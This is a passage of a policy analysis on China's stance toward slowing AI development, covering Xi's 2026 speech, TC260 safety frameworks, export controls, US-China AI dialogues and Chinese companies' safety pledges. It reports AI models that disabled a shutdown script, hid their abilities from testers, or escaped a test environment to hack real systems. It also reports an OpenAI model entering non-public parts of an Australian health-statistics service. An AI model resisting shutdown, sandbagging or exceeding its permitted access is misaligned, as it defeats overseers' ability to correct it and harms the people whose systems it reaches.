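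China endorsed texts at summits hosted by Britain, the Netherlands, France and India, so dislike of other countries' forums cannot fully explain which texts it signs. It seems willing to sign a vague text almost anywhere.

No summit has produced a specific and demanding AI text that China helped to write, so we can't yet separate the two explanations. China would refuse such a text if its main concern is what it would have to give up, but it might sign if its main concern is having a say in the drafting. The nearest precedents are the nuclear test-ban treaty, which China helped to negotiate and signed once it had finished testing, and the anti-satellite pledge, which the United States drew up alone and China rejected. These two cases give some support to the idea that China is more likely to sign a text it helped to draft, at least once signing requires it to give up less.

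The explanations predict that China would reject a slowdown agreement that the United States and its allies drafted among themselves and then presented to Beijing. Their predictions differ only for an agreement that China had helped negotiate from the start.

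## Xi Jinping's warnings about AI and the rules behind them

Only the Party leadership could commit China to a slowdown, so Xi Jinping's words about AI matter more than a diplomat's signature on a summit text. On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a rare public speech about AI. He warned about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop them. He did not suggest that China or anyone else should develop AI more slowly. Chinese regulators have since repeated his warning in official guidance, but China's binding rules still do not limit the capability of the models companies may train.

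### The Shanghai speech

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) set out four principles for governing AI. The second, after openness and innovation, was about risk. Xi wanted governments to build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "is always under human control". Near the end he added that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

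Most of the speech was about spreading AI. Xi urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" by encouraging open-source models and applying AI across industry. He hoped AI would advance "with both speed and stability". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. He also asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but American limits on chip sales are the obvious target.

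His support for open source is hard to reconcile with his wish for control. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the company cannot recall the model or fix every copy. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Xi is not ready to abandon open source, despite the safety concerns, because it gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

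According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who also contributed to DigiChina's collection, the warning was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. She argues that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier.

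If Lu is right, Chinese leaders may worry more as their companies' models improve, which would make mutual restraint more attractive to them. But she also offers a less encouraging explanation, which is that a country that wants to sell AI abroad and lead AI governance has to show foreigners that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open how much of the change is strategic or opportunistic.

It is also unclear what Xi wants to keep under control. Arcesati notes that the Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word for "loss of control", *shikong*, is nearly as flexible. In October 2026 the commerce ministry used it to explain new export controls, which it said would guard against technology getting out of control and spreading improperly. Those controls cover solar panel manufacturing as well as AI. Solar panels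 don't act on their own, so the ministry must have been referring at least partly to the state losing control over who has the technology. Xi was talking about the speed of AI development, and the more natural reading is that he meant losing control of the AI systems themselves. He did not say which systems worried him or what they might do.

Xi was speaking to his own officials as well as to foreign leaders. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee copied his list of measures (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) almost word for word into its safety framework, so his warning was more than a performance for visitors. However, Xi could have given the same speech even if China would never reciprocate Western restraint, since nothing in it requires a Chinese company to give anything up.

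### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in that city a year earlier, as Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported at the time. The founding members include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). More than 150 countries, including the United States, did not join.

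The founding agreement commits the organisation to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but the organisation's practical work is mostly about development. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes the organisation's purpose as closing the "intelligence gap" between richer and poorer countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the organisation at the conference and argued that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI.

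Schaefer sees the organisation as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. In her view, Xi is betting that developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules that others wrote. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she concludes that it is gaining support.

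The organisation is a poor place to negotiate a slowdown as long as the United States is outside it. Of the six countries named above, only China has companies near the frontier, so if the members agreed to limit frontier training, China would be restraining itself alone. Critics of an American pause say no country should do that. The organisation could still help to spread a limit that Washington and Beijing had already agreed on.

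### Earlier statements

Campaigners for an agreement often cite Xi's speech and others like it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that opposes the race to superintelligence, collected them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to argue that China is willing to coordinate. The memo quotes Xi accurately but selectively, including his sentences on human control but omitting his enthusiasm for open source and faster innovation. Several of the other quotations come from scholars, who can influence the government but cannot make promises for it. One of them, Yi Zeng, has warned that AI could cause human extinction.

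The officials MIRI quotes were mostly addressing foreigners. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Of these officials, Zhang came closest to proposing a halt, but he was describing an emergency measure and did not say who would decide to use it. Three months later the foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

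Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to criticising the race itself. At Davos in January 2025, he warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said that China was ready to discuss robust rules under the UN, but did not say what it would give up. A government might talk this way if it believed itself to be in an assurance game, or if it was behind and wanted the leader to slow down.

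In Shanghai that July, Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" and proposed the new organisation. At the same conference Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. At least one person with access to the leadership therefore worries about the same danger as Western advocates of a slowdown.

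None of these officials offered to slow Chinese development, even on the condition that others did so too. This is only weak evidence that they are unwilling, because no Western government had made them an offer. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that AI safety has risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind". If so, the quotations show that Chinese leaders consider the subject respectable, but they don't contain a settled position on slowing down.

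### Three versions of a safety framework

Technical guidance is better evidence than speeches of what Chinese officials think the dangers of AI are. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The framework's first version was broad, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens it to a declaration. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and indirect effects on society. TC260 already recognised that AI might help malicious people acquire knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. It treated loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness and escapes human direction.

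By the time of the second version, in 2025, cheap open models had spread around the world and companies had released models that reason step by step. TC260 responded with more than 30 measures for the people who build, deploy and use AI, including emergency shutdown switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. They also find that the Party remained as focused as before on "information content risks", meaning what AI tells people.

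Loss of control is far more prominent in the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework observes that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether AI will outrun human foresight and control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. Western safety researchers worry about the same incidents. In July, Arcesati had doubted that China's leaders were concerned about such failures as the international AI safety community understands them. The September framework shows that TC260's experts share this concern, but it doesn't establish whether the leaders do.

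TC260 also warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders struggle to audit them. On 10 September, four days before the framework appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

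The framework's first priority is nevertheless to promote innovation and development. So far TC260 only wants to study common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained in a state television interview, reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. A Chinese company that ignores it may therefore displease its regulator, which matters more in China than in many countries.

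Chinese testers are still developing ways to apply that yardstick. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, acknowledged in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing, both of models' safeguards and for hidden weaknesses in open-source components. But in February 2026 a state-backed institute added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

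### What binds Chinese companies

China's main binding rules on chatbots date from 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can keep a model off the Chinese market until they are satisfied, which gives them real power over companies. But the rules exempt research and in-house use that never reach the Chinese public, so a company could train a model far stronger than any rival's and use it for its own AI research without registering it.

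Other measures are weaker. The amended Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI but places no new binding duties on AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's emergency-response standard for AI services consists of guidelines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security address current harms but not emerging frontier risks. It also found no sign that legislators were in a hurry to pass a general AI law. Experts have since written draft laws, which have no legal force.

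The newest controls are on exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) lists 23 AI technologies among the 40, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November.

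One part took effect at once. Until the ministries finish revising the list, anyone exporting a technology on the draft must register first. For example, a Chinese company that licenses a listed training method to a firm in Singapore must report the buyer, the intended use and the price. The rule also covers deals already under way and cases where a foreign owner takes control of the technology. Registration gives the government information about each deal, but the announcement does not require exporters to get approval in order to register.

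The draft would go further, banning the export of 14 technologies and restricting 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, the core technology of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, and AI-driven generation of malicious code. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreign customers only send queries to the model through a programming interface.

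The ministries exempted technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so foreign users can keep the Chinese models they have downloaded. How the exemption applies to models that companies have yet to publish is less clear. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models, which would presumably be stricter for the more dangerous ones.

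| Measure | Does it bind companies? | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes | Public release and content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but with no new duties for AI developers | General cybersecurity |
| TC260 frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | No | Advice on a wide range of risks |
| TC260 emergency-response guidelines | No | Handling of incidents |
| Experts' draft AI laws | No | Nothing yet |
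| Export registration, October 2026 | Yes | Reporting of technology exports |
| Draft export bans and restrictions, October 2026 | Only once the ministries adopt them | Transfer of technology abroad |

None of these measures limits the capability of a model that a Chinese company trains and uses at home. The draft export bans are weak evidence of restraint, because a country racing to lead in AI would also want to keep its best technology from its rivals.

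### Two readings of the rules

China already makes companies satisfy a regulator before they release a chatbot, which the United States mostly does not. Optimists can argue that a state that can delay a product over its political content could also delay one over its ability to design a virus. Schaefer expects the government to follow Xi's speech with more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If regulators started to block dangerous models, China would have much of what it needs to limit releases.

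The other reading is that these rules protect the Party and do not limit AI capabilities. Political review of chatbots fails the test for reciprocity. It is also little evidence that China is willing to slow down, because censorship serves the leadership's interests and a slowdown might not. Lu sees a real change in Beijing's tone but still describes the requirements on the underlying models as modest.

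The second reading fits the present rules better. The rules are good evidence that Beijing can control what its companies release to the Chinese public, but only weak evidence that it would hold back their most advanced research. Even its ability to do so is only partly proven, since checking a finished chatbot is much easier than checking what happens inside a data centre.

A binding limit on releasing powerful open-weight models, imposed for safety, would be stronger evidence. According to Tech Policy Press, an American publication, giving models away brings China goodwill abroad, business for its cloud companies, and investment and talent for its start-ups. Beijing would have to give up some of these benefits. Observers would still need to know whether it had acted out of fear of misuse or to keep its technology at home, and the October proposals contain signs of both motives.

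The export controls also suggest that China pays attention to what other countries do. The commerce ministry justified them partly by noting that all the major economies now control such exports to some degree. In a sense China matched other countries here, but it matched their practice of keeping technology from others.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts believe China has already built a fairly comprehensive system of AI regulation, while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. Some ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety. Others argue that if it is truly worried about frontier AI, it should start by regulating its own companies. Negotiators who take this view would expect the United States to catch up before China made further concessions.

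## The US-China agreements on AI of 2024 and 2026

China and the United States have also negotiated directly about AI, which is closer to what a slowdown would require than a speech or a declaration by dozens of countries. Since 2024 they have affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, opened an official dialogue on AI, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reports a fourth agreement, on military AI. None of the four commits either country to slow its AI development.

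### Geneva and Lima

Washington made the first approach. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk that Beijing initially gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and felt competition over AI was heating up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the subject with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, and eventually the two presidents discussed it too. Gewirtz thinks Beijing changed its mind because other countries were looking to the two strongest powers for leadership and because it saw little downside to talking. This is an American interpretation of Chinese motives, though Gewirtz has no obvious reason to play down a concession his own side had worked for.

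The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. China did not choose its arms control department to lead, which suggests it saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington.

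In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise to make, because letting a machine decide would have meant giving up their own authority, and neither had shown any wish to do so.

The promise also covers very little. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports incoming missiles and the commander has five minutes to respond. A human still makes the decision, so the promise is kept, even though nearly everything the commander knows comes from the AI. Checking even this narrow commitment would require access to some of both countries' most secret systems, and the two presidents arranged no inspections.

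Formal talks then stopped for about two years. Washington seems mostly to blame. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials in the new Trump administration mocked AI safety, and that the United States "didn't even want" a dialogue. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing of the Geneva channel. Generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it, so no technical institution carried it on when the administration changed. The freeze is therefore poor evidence that China was unwilling to talk. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for the two governments to revive the talks.

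### The May summit

According to Gewirtz, the Trump administration began to take the dangers seriously after Anthropic briefed it on Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

The ministry gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety, in which both countries would "check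 brakes before setting off". Asia Society, writing after a US executive order on AI in June, noted that Washington had still issued no statement to match Beijing's.

China would probably have to give up more than the United States to achieve Bessent's aim, because Chinese policy favours open-weight models, which criminals can download too. It is also unclear how far Beijing shares the fear. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in the same ChinaTalk interview as Gewirtz that people in China have been more sceptical about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He tentatively suggests that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than America does. Gewirtz disagrees. He thinks the Party is exceptionally prone to planning for the worst, and is relatively calm because of its assumptions about what AI can do. On Sheehan's account, the two governments may keep worrying about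 different people, but better models could change Chinese minds if Gewirtz is right.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the summit, but they began more than four months after it. On 7 September, China's foreign ministry would say only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). The first round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the trade representative Jamieson Greer led the US side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

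Attaching AI to trade talks lets Bessent and He Lifeng bargain across subjects, and Asia Society notes that Trump has given Bessent the authority to lead the negotiations. But the Treasury has traditionally not had a major role in AI, and Bessent's staff is small. Trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### The September summit and the incident channel

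Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Despite public calls for a slowdown beforehand, the summit's only results on AI were confirmation of the dialogue, a plan for another round in November and an agreement to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

Their accounts match on these points but use different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the new term for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". The American name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House did not announce talks on whether anyone should build AI that far exceeds people.

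Some commentators compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. For an AI warning to be useful, a company has to notice a problem and tell its government. Officials then have to judge it serious enough to report, and their counterparts have to understand the message and know how to respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

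A recent incident shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. The US and China have not said whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case, or Beijing report a similar one in China. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

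At least some people in Beijing have thought about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary suggests starting with a common definition of major risks and of serious loss of control. The governments would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report, which would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. The account doesn't speak officially for the government, so the commentary may have been meant to test reactions.

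China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the channel, but using it could harm its interests. A government that reported an escaped model would be admitting that one of its companies had lost control, and might reveal how capable the model was. A state racing to lead in AI would be tempted to keep quiet, and its rival might never find out. A prompt Chinese warning about an embarrassing incident would therefore be much better evidence of good faith than the agreement to create the channel. Such a warning would be direct evidence of openness, but only indirect evidence of willingness to slow AI development.

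ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. What happened to the Geneva talks shows why that would be useful.

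### Shenzhen and the November round

Officials lowered expectations before Trump and Xi met again. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). On the same day, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that the two countries had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce (*US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, IANS, 2026).

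The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, the same week that Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Their accounts of the AI discussion differed. In China's official account, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

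The next day, Bessent gave a more definite account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, they went well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. China would also have accepted from Trump a principle close to those in two military AI texts it had declined to endorse at international summits.

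Bessent's wording leaves the scope uncertain, though. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of not launching a major operation without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the narrowest version would allow it because a human launched the operation, but the broadest would not. Since the Chinese account does not describe such an agreement, the safest conclusion is that the two leaders discussed human control and that Bessent understood this as a commitment.

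It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred him to "the competent Chinese authorities", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a date. A week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the round as set for November. The governments may have met without publicity, counted the talks around the Shenzhen summit as the round, or missed their own deadline, and there is no known outcome to judge.

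Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left for that meeting mainly concern trade, including tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Rubio expects AI to come up too, but neither government has announced an AI agreement for the leaders to sign there.

### The terms of each agreement

The table treats the military agreement as Bessent reported it.

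| Agreement | What each side gave up | Can the other side verify it? | Who runs it? | What happens if a side breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Very little | No, without access to secret command systems | Nobody | No known penalty |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Officials' time | It can see whether the other side attends | Bessent and He Lifeng led the September talks | The talks lapse, as they did after Geneva |
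| Incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing until there is an incident to report | Only if it learns of an incident some other way | Not announced | No announced penalty |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Possibly some use of autonomous weapons | No | Nobody announced | No announced penalty |

A limit on frontier training would need far stronger institutions than these. Asia Society argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models lack the power to act on the results. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days. The June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release,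 but it is also voluntary and focuses on hacking.

China has the same problem in a different form, because Beijing has not clearly given any one body the job of judging the risks of frontier models. Several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest in AI, as do new technical networks such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. If He and Bessent agreed on a limit, it is hard to say whom they would send to check it. Asia Society expects the two sides to need at least one or two years to build technical exchanges and small confidence-building measures, starting with hacking and the misuse of biology. They take up loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario.

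### What Chinese experts ask for

Several Chinese scholars published their terms for the dialogue around the May summit, and Concordia AI's newsletter collected them. These scholars help shape the debate in China but do not speak for the government. The official press was also receptive. Just before the summit, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called the safety risks of AI "increasingly apparent" and listed them with climate change as a challenge the two countries share.

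Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that talk of an AI race increases mistrust and weakens the incentives for safety, but she considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would begin with narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same danger, such as methods of testing models, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. The best argument for communicating about incidents is one of her worries, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

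Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the US and China to agree on red lines for its use. These red lines would cover cases like the commander who has five minutes to decide whether to trust a machine. They would also require both armed forces to reveal something about how they use AI, which the Lima statement did not.

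Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets the firmest conditions, saying that cooperation must be reciprocal, limited to high-risk subjects and open to developing countries. By reciprocity she means exchanging information, for example on safety incidents and methods of testing models, rather than matching each other's restraint. She says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The foreign ministry's language is similar but vaguer. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson, tied the dialogue to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) and insisted that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI.

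Cai's terms leave little room for a slowdown. She warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services, and a limit on frontier training would affect all three. Xiao's narrow list does not include such a limit. But neither Cai's terms nor Xiao's would rule out a limit that both countries had drafted and applied equally, if the two governments came to see the danger as serious enough. Their demand for a share in the drafting is consistent with how China acted on the nuclear test ban and the anti-satellite pledge.

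Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing again showed its dislike of rules made elsewhere, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. Asked whether this would affect the leaders' meeting, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The meeting still went ahead, so China seems able to complain about American coalitions while it keeps talking to Washington.

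### Narrow, shared and cheap

Each agreement covered a narrow subject in which both governments could see a danger to themselves. China also gave up very little by joining. Neither country wants an accidental nuclear war or a misunderstanding over a runaway model. China may even gain from the talks on testing. Sheehan says that Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones, so they would probably learn more from an exchange of methods. He still favours an exchange, because Americans are safer if Chinese models are better tested. But he warns that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it, and recommends sharing only fairly general information.

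China could have accepted every one of these agreements even if it would never reciprocate restraint. They are still slightly encouraging, because a government determined to avoid the subject could have kept to its initial refusal, and China kept talking while the US tightened its chip rules. The agreements also give the two countries a place to discuss a more demanding deal if they ever want one. Sheehan had very low expectations of a deal in which each country tells the other "If you don't do it, then I won't do it", and six months of summits gave him no reason to raise them.

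Washington has not offered to restrain its frontier AI development, so the record cannot show how China would respond. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That leaves room for a deal between the two countries, but in September he had also been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent, who runs the dialogue for the United States, said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to doubt that an American slowdown was coming.

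## The safety commitments of seventeen Chinese AI companies

Companies would have to carry out any slowdown that Washington and Beijing agreed on, because they train the models. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models, set up safety teams and tell the public more about the risks. None of these promises would require a company to abandon a dangerous model. In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) delayed publishing a model's weights by two weeks, and another, Moonshot AI, weakened a model's hacking abilities before release. Both companies gave reasons related to hacking, and neither cited American restraint.

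### What the companies promised

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and two state telecoms groups. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, joined through its cloud business. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories.

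Seven months earlier, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign the company commitments at the Seoul summit. The table compares the two texts.

| AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a safety leader and specialist teams, and set "realistic" risk baselines | Set thresholds for intolerable risks | The AIIA text gives no consequence for crossing a baseline |
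| Have experts attack and test each model before release or an update | Assess models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | The AIIA text does not mention tests during training |
| Protect training data and users' data | Less detail | The AIIA text is stricter |
| Secure hardware and software, and plan for incidents | Less detail | The AIIA text is stricter |
| Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | The AIIA text sets no deadline and requires no framework |
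| Study the risks of AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Support research on the risks of advanced models | Little |
| No equivalent | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks remain intolerable | Only the Seoul text can require a company to stop |

Suppose a signatory sets a baseline for how much a model may help with cyberattacks, and its newest model exceeds that baseline. The Seoul text requires the company to reduce the risk or give up the model. The AIIA text requires a process for identifying and reducing risks, but it allows the company to release the model after taking whatever measures it considers appropriate. Of the seventeen companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have also signed the Seoul text, so they have promised to stop in some circumstances, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have not.

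The two texts also differ in the dangers they emphasise. The AIIA signatories agreed to prioritise testing how well large models reason and how reliably they work in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests would be useful to a hospital, but they do not measure whether a model could help someone make a virus. The AIIA text never mentions biological or chemical weapons. The closest it comes to addressing loss of control is asking companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

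Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, gives more weight to the similarities. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but almost all stayed out. They then signed a similar text with a Chinese name and sponsor. Singer sees this as a familiar pattern, in which Beijing recasts an international idea as a domestic one before accepting it. It also fits China's reluctance to sign texts that other governments have drafted.

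This is a kind of matching, since Chinese companies made safety promises after Western companies had. But they copied the easier promises and left out the one that could require them to give up a model. Singer suggests that the government saw red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. If that is right, the omission was deliberate and is modest evidence against the idea that Beijing wanted its companies to hold back in 2024.

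The pledge could still lead to something stronger. A think tank under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced it, and companies in China tend to take such backing seriously. Singer notes that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But two years after the pledge, China's binding rules still don't limit what a company may train.

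### Compliance and the disputed second round

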